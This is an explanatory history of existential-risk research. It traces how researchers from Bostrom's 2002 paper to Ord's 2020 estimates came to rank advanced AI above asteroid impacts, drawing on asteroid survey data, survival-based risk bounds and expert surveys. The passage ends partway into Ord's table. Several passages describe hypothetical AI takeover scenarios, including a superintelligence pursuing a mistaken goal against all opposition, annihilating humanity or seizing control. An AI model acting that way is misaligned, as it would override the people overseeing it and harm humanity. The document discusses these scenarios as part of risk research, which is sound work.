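# How existential-risk researchers came to rank AI far above asteroids, 2002 to 2020

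## What an existential risk is, and where Bostrom placed asteroids and AI in 2002

Existential risk research is the study of dangers that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. It became a distinct field in the early 2000s. By 2020, many of its leading researchers and some of their donors considered advanced artificial intelligence (AI) far more dangerous than an asteroid impact or any other natural hazard. These researchers are often said to have started with asteroids and moved to AI later. Did they, and if so, why?

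Three organisations matter most in explaining how the ranking changed. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford University in 2005 to study big-picture questions about human civilisation, and it closed in 2024. 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that also began in Oxford, advises people on how to do the most good with their careers. Open Philanthropy is an American grant-maker funded mainly by Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. None of them existed in 2002, when Bostrom published the paper that gave the field much of its vocabulary.

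Natural risks, such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanic eruptions, do not arise from human activity. Anthropogenic risks are caused by humans and include nuclear war, engineered pandemics and advanced AI. A global catastrophic risk is a risk of very great harm worldwide, whether or not humanity could recover. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. A war that killed a billion people but left the survivors able to rebuild would be a global catastrophe but not an existential one, as would the impact of an asteroid big enough to ruin harvests everywhere but too small to kill everyone.

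### Bostrom's definition

Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, defined existential risks using a grid of scope and intensity. Scope is how many people a risk threatens, and can be personal, local or global. Intensity is how badly each of them would suffer, and can be endurable or terminal. A stolen car is personal and endurable, and a fatal car crash is personal and terminal. A recession in one country is local and endurable, and genocide is local and terminal. Thinning of the ozone layer is global but endurable. Existential risks are those in the global and terminal box, which Bostrom marked with an X. If the worst happened, such a risk would wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

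Bostrom's definition covers more than extinction because he counted some outcomes other than death as "terminal." For a single person, these included a life sentence and severe brain damage. The definition excludes disasters from which humanity as a whole could recover, such as the Black Death, both world wars, or a hypothetical nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan.

Besides placing risks on the grid, Bostrom considered their probability. He meant subjective probability, which is how strongly someone believes something on the evidence they have, expressed as a number, rather than a measured frequency. His example is the first atomic bomb test, which some people at the time worried might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have done so, but Bostrom still counted the test as the first man-made existential risk because nobody could then rule the disaster out.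 He needed subjective probability because, as he noted, most of the serious existential risks have no precedent, whereas researchers can use small meteor impacts to help estimate the chance of a large one.

He then divided existential risks into four classes, with names that play on T. S. Eliot's line about the world ending with a whimper.

- **Bangs** are sudden disasters, accidental or deliberate, that drive intelligent life extinct. An engineered virus that killed everyone would be a bang.
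- **Crunches** leave people alive but permanently stop them from reaching "posthumanity", Bostrom's word for a society of technologically enhanced beings with much longer lives and greater abilities. Civilisation might collapse, for example, after using up the coal, oil and ores that a primitive society would need to climb back.
- **Shrieks** are futures in which some form of posthumanity arrives, but only a very narrow part of what would have been possible and desirable. A computer copy of one person's mind might make itself smarter and smarter, seize control, and remake the world to suit its own preferences.
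- **Whimpers** are slow. A posthuman civilisation gradually and irrevocably loses the things people value, perhaps because competition eliminates every being that spends resources on something as unproductive as play.

These classes reflect a particular view of what the future is for. In their history of the field, *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, Beard and Torres (2024) call its first wave explicitly transhumanist and techno-utopian. The description fits Bostrom's definition, under which humanity would suffer an existential disaster if it lived on contentedly but never got past its present technology. AI can also meet the definition in more ways than an asteroid can. An impact can cause a bang, or a crunch if civilisation never recovers. A superintelligence (an intellect that greatly exceeds human abilities in almost every field) could exterminate humanity or leave an advanced civilisation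 permanently pursuing the wrong goals.

### The ranking of the bangs

Bostrom listed eleven bangs, roughly in order of how likely he thought each was to cause extinction.

| Rank | Bang | What Bostrom had in mind |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology | Someone releases self-replicating machines that destroy the biosphere |
| 2 | Nuclear holocaust | All-out war, possibly with larger arsenals than those of the Cold War |
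| 3 | Simulation shutdown | Humanity lives in a computer simulation and somebody switches it off |
| 4 | Badly programmed superintelligence | Its makers give it goals that lead it to annihilate humanity |
| 5 | Genetically engineered biological agent | A virus that spreads unnoticed and then kills nearly everyone |
| 6 | Accidental misuse of nanotechnology | Replicating machines escape control ("grey goo") |
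| 7 | Something unforeseen | A catch-all |
| 8 | Physics disasters | A particle accelerator sets off a process that destroys the Earth |
| 9 | Naturally occurring disease | A pandemic, helped along by travel, food trade and city life |
| 10 | Asteroid or comet impact | A body probably 3 to 10 km across |
| 11 | Runaway global warming | Greenhouse heating that feeds on itself |

Bostrom put the misuse of molecular nanotechnology first. This refers to hypothetical machines that build things atom by atom. He thought a destructive replicator would be considerably easier to build than a defence against one. He also thought governments would struggle to control such replicators, because making them would require no rare isotopes or conspicuous factories, and he expected rival states to race each other for the technology. Few people in the field would rank it first today, since worry about nanotechnology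 faded in the following years.

Bostrom could give figures for asteroids. A body 1 km or more across hits the Earth about once every half a million years, or roughly one chance in 5,000 per century, and most of these would be too small to cause human extinction. The asteroid that scientists link to the extinction of the dinosaurs was 10 to 15 km across.

Bostrom gave superintelligence one paragraph and no numerical estimate of the risk. Programmers might mistakenly turn a subgoal, something the machine should pursue only as a means, into a final goal, and the machine might then be clever enough to pursue it against all opposition. In his example, people ask a superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem, and it converts the solar system into a computer to do so, killing the person who posed the problem. He thought the version common in the mass media, a conventional war between humans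 and robots of about human ability, was extremely improbable.

In 2002 Bostrom ranked AI, a danger nobody could measure, six places above asteroids, whose danger astronomers could measure. Readers who distrust subjective probabilities will distrust the ranking for that reason, but he offered it as "a basis for further discussion" rather than as a set of firm claims. He also gave no probability for any single bang, so the ranking doesn't show whether the fourth-ranked bang was twice as likely as the tenth or ten thousand times as likely.

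Bostrom described asteroid impact as "a very low probability risk", and he left the other astronomical hazards (supernovae, gamma-ray bursts, solar flares) and supervolcanoes off the list as too unlikely. AI appears among his shrieks as well as his bangs. "Flawed superintelligence" is the second shriek, and the third, a repressive world government, could come about if a small group controlled the first superintelligence and chose its goals. He thought the shrieks had "substantial probability", so AI's fourth place among the bangs understates how much of his worry was about AI.

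He did give a number for all existential risks together. He wrote that it would be "misguided" to put the probability of an existential disaster below 25%, and that the best estimate might be considerably higher. He called this a subjective opinion, gave no timeframe for it, and did not calculate it from the entries on his lists. His case for studying the subject did not depend on it, because he thought even a 1% chance would deserve very serious attention given the stakes.

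Bostrom wrote that the greatest existential risks over the next couple of centuries seem to come from the activities of advanced civilisations. The exceptions he named were simulation shutdown, unforeseen risks, hostile aliens and asteroid or comet impact. Natural disease, ninth on his list, is not among them, perhaps because he attributes so much of its danger to modern travel and crowding. He reasoned partly that natural hazards had not killed off humanity in hundreds of thousands of years, though he cautioned that survivors may be poor judges of how safe they have been.

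### Asteroid searches and early superintelligence

Bostrom ranked asteroids low, but he still wanted to reduce the risk from them. Some of the "lesser existential risks", he wrote, "can be countered fairly cheaply", and his first example was mapping near-Earth objects, the asteroids and comets whose orbits bring them close to Earth's. He suggested more money for NASA's tracking programme and for the Space Guard Foundation, a private body with the same aim. He wrote that astronomers had catalogued only a small fraction of the potentially hazardous bodies, and that a rocket with a nuclear bomb would have a good chance of diverting one if they spotted it in time. Later surveys did much to close the gap in the catalogue.

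The ranking orders dangers by probability, so a low-ranked danger can still be worth spending money on if the remedy is cheap. Bostrom was already thinking about where extra money would have the most effect. He remarked in a note that a million dollars would make a vast difference to research on existential risks but would be "like a drop in the ocean" if spent on world peace.

In 2002, Bostrom wanted superintelligence to arrive early, and before nanotechnology. This was part of a policy he called differential technological development, which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up those that protect against them. He conceded that superintelligence has its own dangers, but argued that humanity will have to face them sooner or later and can still influence the order in which the technologies arrive. Superintelligence could advise on policy and speed up work on nanotechnology,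 which would shorten the dangerous interval between the first destructive replicators and an adequate defence, whereas nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer. He allowed for one main exception. If it matters that superintelligence comes from uploading human minds rather than from programming an AI, nanotechnology would help, because it would make uploading much easier.

The argument depends on the premise that the risks from AI stay about the same whenever it arrives. If more years of preparation would make a badly programmed superintelligence less likely, then hurrying adds risk, which Bostrom did not weigh in 2002. He also used nanotechnology as the worked example for his most drastic proposal, that states should be ready as a last resort to use force against a country that refuses to regulate a lethal technology. He ranked AI high on his list of dangers, but he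 was also counting on it as a remedy.

### Writers before 2002

People once thought about the end of humanity mainly in terms of natural disaster. Many of the earliest novels about it dealt with natural causes, according to Beard and Torres, and Lord Byron reportedly talked with friends about hurling mountains at an approaching comet. But Muehlhauser's (2012) timeline of machine intelligence as an existential risk begins with the novelist Samuel Butler, who worried in 1863 that people were creating their own successors. Scientists began to give global catastrophe serious attention after the Second World War, chiefly because of nuclear weapons. If there was a general turn from natural to man-made dangers, it came about half a century before Bostrom's paper.

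The authors he drew on all wrote after that turn. Bostrom called the Canadian philosopher John Leslie's survey of extinction threats excellent. Leslie (1996), in *The End of the World*, opened with a chapter on war, pollution and disease and covered the remaining threats in one called "Other Dangers". The engineer Ronald Bracewell reproduced the full list in his review, *Apocalypse sooner or later* (Times Higher Education, 1996). Nuclear war comes first among the risks that people already recognised. Asteroids and comets come after volcanic eruptions among the risks people often overlooked, which also include nanotechnology and computers. Leslie sorted the risks by how familiar they were, so the list does not rank them by probability, but natural hazards do not come first in it.

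Leslie was blunter in a newspaper article of the same year, *The end is nigh* (1996). He listed impacts among the "more exotic dangers" and guessed that grey goo was two or three centuries off. He saw computers as a nearer danger because they helped to control nuclear weapons, they ran information systems that might fail catastrophically, and some AI researchers thought it might be a good thing if computers replaced humans entirely. He raised his estimate of the chance of extinction within five centuries from 5% to 40% because of the "doomsday argument", which holds that our place in history would be less extraordinary if humanity were to die out soon than if vast numbers of people were still to come. Bostrom did not accept that the argument applies to our actual situation, so he could not have fully adopted Leslie's pessimism.

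Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, caused a stir with a magazine article, *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000). He feared robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology because their products could copy themselves and because small groups could use them without large facilities or rare materials. He wanted people to give up the most dangerous lines of research. The article says almost nothing about natural risks, and the only astronomical threats it mentions, in a passage about leaving the Earth, are billions of years away.

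Eliezer Yudkowsky held the views on AI closest to Bostrom's. He worked at the Singularity Institute, a small non-profit that set out to build a benevolent AI. Bostrom referred readers to an early version of Yudkowsky's work for a fuller analysis of badly programmed superintelligence. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, noted that AI stood "number four out of eleven" on Bostrom's list, which was already circulating. Like Bostrom, he argued for tackling AI first because success with it would reduce the risk from nanotechnology more than the other way round. Fear of nanotechnology was a large part of why he was in a hurry. A satirical forum post, *Is rushing friendly AI our best hope of preventing grey goo*, quotes a 1999 message in which he gave humanity at most a 30% chance of survival and expected a nanotechnology war before 2015, with transhuman AI most realistically arriving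 in 2020.

Bostrom's first audience shared that fear. He presented an early version of his paper in April 2001 at a gathering of the Foresight Institute, which the engineer Eric Drexler had set up to prepare society for nanotechnology. Bostrom announced the draft on the institute's site in *Paper Analyzes Human Extinction Scenarios*, noting that it gave destructive nanotechnology "particular attention". The setting may have influenced what he placed first, although he gave reasons for his choice.

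In 2002, Bostrom already ranked AI above asteroids as an existential risk, but below nanotechnology, nuclear war and the possibility that we live in a simulation that somebody might switch off. He wrote that a comet or asteroid strike was probably the only significant existential risk before the middle of the twentieth century, but added that such strikes, like nuclear war, were "mere preludes" to the risks of the twenty-first century.

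## Why asteroids came to be seen as a measured and largely solved risk

In 2002, Bostrom recommended funding a better map of near-Earth objects. NASA had begun a formal programme to make one four years earlier. Astronomers call the search Spaceguard, after an asteroid-warning system in a 1973 novel by Arthur C. Clarke. Within about a decade, it had found most of the asteroids that could cause a worldwide disaster, so people could roughly estimate the remaining danger.

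### The search

The plan dates from *The Spaceguard Survey*, a NASA workshop's 1992 report to the US Congress. The report argued that the worst danger from an impact was its effect on the climate. A body more than 1 or 2 km across would throw enough dust into the stratosphere to cool the whole planet, destroy harvests and perhaps cause society to collapse. Smaller bodies could do severe damage, but only locally. Observers were finding several Earth-crossing asteroids a month, and at that rate even a survey of the large ones would take more than a century. The workshop proposed a network of six 2.5-metre telescopes, costing about $50 million to build and $10 million a year to run. It expected them to find over 90% of the threatening asteroids larger than 1 km within two decades. There would usually be time to act, because an asteroid on a dangerous orbit typically passes fairly close to Earth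 hundreds of times before it hits.

In 1998 NASA agreed with Congress to find 90% of the near-Earth asteroids over 1 km by 2008. LINEAR, the most productive search of the early years, used two one-metre Air Force telescopes, much smaller than those the workshop had wanted. NASA missed the deadline. The National Research Council's *Defending Planet Earth* (2010), a review by the research arm of the US science academies, put the share found at nearly 85%.

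To work out what share of asteroids they have found, astronomers need to know how many exist. Ordinary telescopes are poor at this because a small pale asteroid can look as bright as a large dark one. In *NEOWISE Observations of Near-Earth Objects*, Mainzer, Grav and colleagues (2011) used an infrared space telescope, since the heat an asteroid gives off is a much better guide to its size. The telescope detected asteroids in the same way whether or not they were already known, so the team could work out which kinds it tended to miss and correct for them. From a sample of 428 asteroids, 314 of them already discovered by other observers, they estimated that there were 981 near-Earth asteroids over 1 km, give or take 19. Astronomers had by then found 911 of them, or 93%, according to JPL's *NASA Space Telescope Finds Fewer Asteroids Near Earth* (2011). None of the 911 threatens the Earth in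 the next few centuries. Astronomers also believed they had found every near-Earth asteroid of about 10 km, the size of the one that probably killed the dinosaurs.

NASA has done worse with the harder goal Congress set in 2005, which was to find 90% of asteroids over 140 m by 2020. Open Philanthropy (2013), in a short review of asteroid risk as a possible cause to fund, cited an estimate that even finishing ten years late would cost about $50 million a year, when NASA was getting about $20 million. By late 2022 astronomers had found around 10,000 of these asteroids, or some 40% of the estimated total. That estimate had risen from about 13,200 in the work by Mainzer and colleagues to roughly 25,000.

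### How finding an asteroid lowers the risk

Discovering an asteroid does not by itself change its orbit or whether it will hit the Earth in the next century. The National Research Council compares a survey to looking both ways before crossing the street, which doesn't affect the cars but makes it much easier to judge whether it is sensible to cross.

Finding asteroids lowers the assessed risk of an impact. Astronomers assign each undiscovered asteroid the population's average chance of hitting the Earth, about 1.6 in a billion per year. In 2010 they estimated that there were 940 asteroids over 1 km, which implies one impact about every 665,000 years. The Council rounds this to 700,000. Once astronomers find one of these asteroids and work out its orbit, they replace the average with an assessment of that particular asteroid. They can nearly always rule out a collision for the next century.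 If they cannot, they track it closely and start considering countermeasures.

| Diameter | Average time between impacts | Expected scale of damage |
|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 2,000 years | Local |
| 140 m | 30,000 years | Regional |
| 300 m | 100,000 years | Continental |
| 1 km | 700,000 years | Possible global catastrophe |
| 5 km | 30 million years | Above the threshold for global catastrophe |
| 10 km | 100 million years | Mass extinction |

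One impact in 700,000 years is a chance of 1 in 7,000 per century. If astronomers have yet to find 7% of the asteroids over 1 km, the remaining risk is 7% of that, or about 1 in 100,000 per century. This estimate assumes that the missing asteroids are much like the ones already found, but they may differ because surveys find the easiest ones to see first. The Council also warned that its model of asteroid orbits becomes less reliable once a survey is more than 90% complete.

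That figure is the chance of a "possible global catastrophe", which is far less severe than extinction. Even before anyone searched for asteroids, the chance of a 10 km impact was only about one in a million per century. Finding all the asteroids of that size would remove most of that risk, leaving only the risk from comets.

The Council also expressed the risk as expected deaths per year, which is the number of deaths an impact would cause multiplied by how often such impacts happen. It assumed that a 1.5 km asteroid would kill a tenth of the world's population and that one over 10 km would kill everybody. On those assumptions, expected deaths were more than 1,000 a year before Spaceguard and 91 a year once astronomers had found 85% of the large asteroids. For comparison, the Council listed 3 to 7 deaths a year from shark attacks and 36,000 from earthquakes. The asteroid figures are averages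 over many thousands of years with hardly any deaths and one year with an enormous number.

The Council credited the fall to Spaceguard, but the figures also depend on the modelling. Open Philanthropy quotes the planetary scientist Clark Chapman, who explained in 2004 that an earlier estimate of 3,000 deaths a year had dropped to about 1,000 partly because scientists now thought that there were fewer large asteroids and that only a bigger one could cause a global disaster. By 2012 Alan Harris, whose calculations gave the Council its figure of 91, estimated 250 deaths a year before the surveys and 64 after them. The size of the fall is uncertain, but there clearly was one, because most of the expected deaths came from large asteroids and astronomers now know where most of those are.

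### The price of a life saved

Expected deaths leave out the people who would have lived later, who matter most to many existential-risk researchers. Matheny (2007) counted them in *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction*. He considered a $20 billion system to detect and deflect asteroids that would halve a one-in-a-million chance of an extinction-level impact this century. If humanity would otherwise last another 1.6 million years with a population of 10 billion, the system would save 8 billion years of life on average, at a cost of $2.50 per year of life. That cost is low almost entirely because of the assumed length of the future, and it would be far higher if only people alive today were counted.

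Matheny wrote about human extinction in general and used asteroids "by way of example". Five years after Bostrom had placed them tenth among the bangs, asteroids were still the natural choice for a worked calculation, because researchers could look up how often they strike and make a reasonable estimate of the cost. Their frequent appearance in the early literature is therefore weak evidence that researchers thought them the biggest danger.

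In *How cost-effective are efforts to detect near-Earth-objects?*, a working draft from Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, Newberry (2021) looked back at what the real searches had achieved. He put their total cost at $600 million. He used the same risk before the searches as Bostrom, 1 in 5,000 per century, and assumed that an impact by a body of 1 to 10 km would kill 1.9 billion people. For the chance that early warning would avert those deaths, he used 1 in 20 as a placeholder because the evidence is so thin. The result is about $31,600 per life saved, far below the $9 million or so that he gives as a typical government value for a life but well above the $3,500 he gives for the best traditional charities. Detection looks better when future generations are counted, and for a humanity that settled the Solar System he estimated hundreds of millions of future lives per dollar.

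Newberry also estimated the cost of finishing the search. He started from a remaining risk of 1 in 120,000 per century, a figure from the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, and got about $75,000 per life saved. But he assumed that further work could bring expected deaths close to zero, and he left out the 1-in-20 factor he had applied to past work. Restoring that factor raises the cost to about $1.5 million per life, nearly fifty times that of the earlier searches. *Evaluating Investments in Asteroid Detection*, from the Darden School of Business, reports that governments have in practice spent between $45,000 and $18.3 million to save a life, so many of them might still think the search worth funding. Even so, it had become much worse value for money because the earlier searches had been so successful.

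### What the search leaves open

"Largely solved" is a fair description of the risk from large asteroids, but less so of the risk from comets. Long-period comets take more than 200 years to orbit the Sun and are too far away to see for most of that time. No proposed survey could catalogue them all, and astronomers would have between a few months and a few years of warning if a new one were on a collision course. Before Spaceguard, these comets made up perhaps 1% of the total impact risk, so astronomers sensibly concentrated on asteroids. The comets' share grows as the asteroid risk falls, and the National Research Council expected that they might dominate the remaining risk once a survey had found most asteroids over 140 m.

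Comets matter even more if the concern is extinction. Above 2 km, the number of near-Earth asteroids drops very steeply, more so than the number of comets. A NASA team that Open Philanthropy quotes thought it possible, "perhaps even likely", that long-period comets cause most impacts large enough for mass extinction. Spaceguard may therefore have dealt with most of the expected deaths from impacts while leaving much of the very small extinction risk unchanged.

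Smaller asteroids, which could destroy a city but not end civilisation, are more likely than large ones to kill people in any given century. The object that flattened some 2,000 square kilometres of Siberian forest in 1908 may have been only 30 to 50 m across. In a simulation that the Council describes, more than a tenth of the objects over 50 m that were due to hit the Earth within 50 years hit it before anyone had discovered them.

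Defence also requires a way to deflect an asteroid once it has been detected. In September 2022 NASA deliberately crashed its DART spacecraft into Dimorphos, a body about 160 m across that orbits a larger asteroid, and shortened its orbital period by roughly half an hour. This showed that a spacecraft can push a small asteroid. Nobody has tried to move an asteroid several kilometres across, which has thousands of times the mass. NASA engineers had concluded in 2006 that nuclear explosions near the target would be 10 to 100 times as effective as the other methods they studied. They also thought deflection missions might have to be 100 to 1,000 times more reliable than space missions of the time.

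In early 2025, astronomers briefly put the chance that the asteroid 2024 YR4, about 60 m across, would hit the Earth in 2032 at around 3%. Further observations ruled the collision out. Something similar had happened in 2004 with Apophis, which is several times wider. Both cases fit the Council's account, in which a discovery can raise the assessed risk for a while and better knowledge of the orbit usually lowers it again.

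The tools for finding asteroids are still improving. The Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile, which released its first images in 2025, should find a very large number of them. NEO Surveyor, an infrared space telescope designed for the 140 m goal, was still under construction in October 2026, when NASA (2026) reported on its sunshade. China plans a warning system with spacecraft that would watch for asteroids approaching from the direction of the Sun, where telescopes on the ground can hardly see (Jones, 2026, *China announces plan to build early-warning system for dangerous asteroids*). In ABC News' *Asteroid Day marks a decade of planetary defense progress* (2026), scientists still asked for more detection and warned that asteroids will otherwise hurt and kill people. Their case is good, but it mostly concerns the danger to cities.

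### The argument from survival

Asteroids are only one natural hazard, and a list of natural hazards might omit one that nobody has thought of. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) avoided this problem in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* by using how long humanity has survived to bound the total risk from all natural hazards. Their argument has four premises.

1. Modern humans have existed for at least 200,000 years. Fossils from Ethiopia are about 195,000 years old, and a less certain find from Morocco is about 315,000.
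2. The yearly chance of extinction from natural causes has stayed roughly constant over that time, or has fallen.
3. If that chance is *μ* per year, the probability of surviving *t* years is *e*^(−*μt*).
4. If a rate would have made such a long survival extremely improbable, it is probably not the true rate.

If the chance of natural extinction were 1 in 87,000 a year, *μt* would be 200,000 divided by 87,000, or 2.3, and the probability of lasting 200,000 years would be about 10%. Surviving that long would be lucky but plausible. At 1 in 14,000 a year, *μt* is about 14 and the probability is below one in a million. The paper concludes with modest confidence that the true rate is below 1 in 87,000, and with near certainty that it is below 1 in 14,000. Counting from the origin of the genus *Homo*, some two million years ago, tightens the 1 in 87,000 bound to 1 in 870,000.

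The 10% is the probability of surviving so long if the rate were 1 in 87,000, not the probability that the rate is 1 in 87,000. Calculating the latter also requires a prior view about which rates are plausible. The bounds are upper limits, not estimates. A rate of 1 in 87,000 a year comes to about 1 in 870 over a century, which is far higher than anyone's estimate for asteroids. The bounds are loose, but they cover every natural hazard at once, including comets and hazards that nobody has identified.

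The survival record is subject to an observation selection effect, a bias Bostrom had warned of in 2002, because only survivors can look back on it. If it takes 200,000 years to produce a species that can date fossils, every species that dates its own fossils will find that it has survived for at least 200,000 years, so that figure can't be used to estimate the risk.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues reply that the objection works only if observers can hardly ever appear early. If extinction typically comes after 1,000 years and scientific observers take a million years on average to arise, most species die out first. The few that produce observers do so unusually quickly, so those observers look back on roughly 1,000 years of history, not 200,000. A long record is therefore still evidence against a high extinction rate. In the simplest model, the selection effect raises the bounds by less than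 a factor of two, however slowly observers tend to arise.

The reply fails if observers take a fixed, or nearly fixed, time to develop. The paper acknowledges this but argues that such a rigid timetable is implausible. Symbolic art and advanced tools became widespread in Europe and western Asia about 45,000 years ago, but there are signs of both in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago, so the timing seems to have varied considerably. The paper also checks its bounds against evidence that depends much less on human survival. *Homo erectus* lasted over 1.7 million years, fossil mammals died out at rates well within the bounds, and mass extinctions have occurred about once every 30 million years. The objection is sound in principle, but natural extinction would be likely in the next century only under a strange theory of human development.

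Supervolcanoes are the most difficult case for the argument. An older estimate put eruptions of more than 1,000 cubic kilometres of material at about one every 1.1 million years, while a later one put them at one every 17,000 years. If every such eruption killed everyone, the later rate would exceed the upper bound of 1 in 87,000 a year for human extinction. Evidently they don't all do so, since humans lived through a much larger eruption 74,000 years ago, and archaeologists have found communities in South Africa that did well both before and after it. Far larger volcanic events, of the kind that geologists link to mass extinctions, come only once every 20 to 30 million years. The survival record therefore shows that the risk is low, but nobody can rule out an eruption over the next century, as telescopes can for an asteroid impact, and nobody knows how to prevent one.

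This reassurance does not extend to new technology. Humanity's survival for 200,000 years cannot show that nuclear weapons, engineered viruses or advanced AI are safe, because nearly all of that time passed without them. Modern life can also make an old hazard worse. Air travel might spread a disease that would once have died out locally, or a government might mistake a small asteroid impact for a nuclear attack and retaliate. The bound is still somewhat useful in such cases. For example, a claim that a natural disease has a greater than 1 in 1,000 chance of ending humanity each year implies that modern conditions have multiplied the risk at least 14 times.

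"An Upper Bound for the Background Rate of Human Extinction" concludes that man-made extinction risks are probably greater than natural ones, with the caveat that this part "relies far more on speculation". Its main illustration uses President Kennedy's remark that the odds of nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis were between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in a thousand would cause extinction, the risk in 1962 alone was more than four times the paper's most cautious ceiling on annual natural risk. The one in a thousand is an assumption, though, and the paper offers no comparable calculation for AI. Low natural risk makes it easier for AI to rank above asteroids, since even a modest probability of extinction from AI would be enough, but someone still has to argue for that probability.

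### Why AI has no Spaceguard

Spaceguard looks like a model for reducing other risks. Congress set a numerical target, NASA met it a few years late for a modest sum, and most of the assessed risk disappeared. Open Philanthropy, which later decided against funding asteroid work, called the risk "extremely quantifiable" and contrasted it with nuclear war.

The asteroid survey would be hard to copy for AI. Astronomers can estimate how many large asteroids there are, and therefore how many they still have to find. AI researchers have no such count of dangerous systems. Astronomers can also use the theory of gravity to predict an orbit for a century or more, so they can rule out an asteroid as a threat for a long time. AI researchers have no comparable theory for predicting how a system more capable than any existing one would behave, and its developers may change it within a month. NASA had a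 clear target, to find 90% of the asteroids over 1 km, but nobody has agreed on a measurement that would show that 90% of the risk from AI was gone. Researchers who wanted to rank AI against asteroids could base their figure for asteroids on counting and tracking them, but would have to ask people for their opinions to get one for AI.

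## How AI and asteroids were given numbers, from the 2008 Oxford survey to The Precipice

Bostrom's 2002 list ranked the dangers but gave none of them a probability. In 2008, his institute asked a group of people to estimate the probabilities.

### The 2008 survey

In July 2008 the Future of Humanity Institute hosted a four-day conference in Oxford on global catastrophic risks. Its topics included nuclear terrorism, pandemics, comets, nanotechnology and insurance (Oxford Martin School, *Global Catastrophic Risks*, 2008). *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reported the results of an informal questionnaire that asked participants for their best guess at the chance of various disasters before 2100, at three levels of severity. These were the median answers.

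| Cause | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| All wars, including civil wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| Biggest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Biggest nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Biggest natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |
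| All nuclear terrorism | 15% | 1% | 0.03% |
| Extinction from any cause | – | – | 19% |

AI ranks seventh of the eight risks by its estimated chance of killing a million people, but joint first by its chance of causing extinction. The median estimate for AI is the same for a billion deaths as for extinction, which suggests that respondents expected an AI capable of killing a billion people to go on to kill everyone. They thought a natural pandemic that killed a million people was more likely than not, but put the chance of one killing everyone at only 1 in 2,000.

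The survey's table does not include asteroids. Sandberg and Bostrom did not mean their list to cover all the biggest risks, and they invited respondents to add others. Some added asteroid and comet impacts, totalitarian world government, or contamination brought back by space probes, but the published results give no probabilities for these additions. The survey is therefore not evidence that experts ranked AI above asteroids, since nobody asked them to compare the two. The only natural hazard in the table is the natural pandemic, and its median estimated probability of causing extinction is a hundredth of AI's.

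The Global Catastrophic Risks Conference's *Lecture Abstracts* (2008) lists two speakers on asteroid and comet impacts. David Morrison reported that the Spaceguard search had already catalogued more than 80% of the most dangerous near-Earth asteroids. William Napier thought prompt extinction unlikely, but warned that the usual estimates extrapolated from 30 years of observation and might miss rare, very large comets and their debris. One lecture, by Yudkowsky, was devoted to AI.

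The survey has other weaknesses. People who choose to attend a four-day conference on global catastrophes probably worry about them more than most people do. Sandberg and Bostrom did not state how many people replied. They also left out blank answers, which would push the medians up if some of the blanks meant zero. The categories overlap, since a nuclear war is also a war, so adding up the rows would count some risks twice. Sandberg and Bostrom advised taking the results "with a grain of salt" and named two biases that might have distorted them. Unpacking bias leads people to give a danger a higher total probability when it is split into parts. The availability heuristic leads them to overrate whatever comes easily to mind, as catastrophes did at this conference.

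### What happened to nanotechnology

In 2002, Bostrom put the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first. Respondents to the 2008 survey still rated it as likely as AI to cause extinction, and more likely than AI to cause disasters at the two lower levels of severity. Two speakers at the conference, Mike Treder and Chris Phoenix, called molecular manufacturing a "near-future development", though they said nobody knew how long it would take.

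By the end of the 2010s, atomic manufacturing had almost disappeared from the rankings. 80,000 Hours' *The case for reducing existential risks*, first published in 2017, mentions it in half a sentence, as one of several technologies that seem "significantly less imminent" and that people therefore see as less dangerous. The best-known table of existential risks, which Toby Ord published in 2020, has no line for it. It presumably belongs under "other anthropogenic risks", to which Ord gave a combined chance of 1 in 50.

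Nobody had shown that destructive replicators were impossible or that defending against them would be easy, but they came to seem less likely to be built in time to end the world this century. Molecular assemblers came no nearer, while machine learning improved quickly and in public. Some forecasters who debated extinction in 2022 still listed nanobots among the means an AI might use to kill people.

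The estimate for AI had not risen over this period. The median in the 2008 Oxford survey was 5%, and the 80,000 Hours figure in 2017 was about 4%. The small drop means little, because the two figures came from different people answering different questions. AI evidently came to rank first alone because nanotechnology, which had shared the top place, dropped below it.

### How 80,000 Hours reached 4%

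The 4% is the product of two survey results. Katja Grace and colleagues had polled about 350 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Their median estimate was a 75% chance, by the end of the century, of machines able to carry out all work tasks better than humans. They also put a 5% chance on the outcome being "extremely bad", for example human extinction. 80,000 Hours multiplied the two:

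0.75 × 0.05 = 0.0375, or about 4%.

The calculation is simple but open to several objections. "Extremely bad" covers more than extinction, and the product of two medians need not be the median of respondents' views. The researchers also gave very different dates for human-level AI depending on how the question was worded, as 80,000 Hours acknowledged. It suspected that people who make their living from AI would be too optimistic about it, and that people who study existential risk would give high estimates because they had chosen the subject for its importance. Grace's team later polled a much larger group of 2,778 AI researchers. Between 38% and 51% of them, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance to extinction or something equally bad.

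80,000 Hours put the chance of a kilometre-wide asteroid hitting the Earth at 1 in 5,000 per century, the same figure Bostrom used in 2002. It acknowledged that such an impact might well not cause extinction. Drawing on then-unpublished work by Ord, it added that all natural risks together were very unlikely to exceed 1 in 300 per century. On these figures, AI was about 200 times as dangerous as asteroids, but only 12 times as dangerous as all natural risks together at their upper limit.

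### Ord's estimates

Ord, who worked at the Future of Humanity Institute and was a trustee of 80,000 Hours, published *The Precipice* in March 2020. It includes his estimates of the chance of an existential catastrophe from each cause within the next hundred years.

| Chance of each in the next 100 years | Causes |
|---|---|
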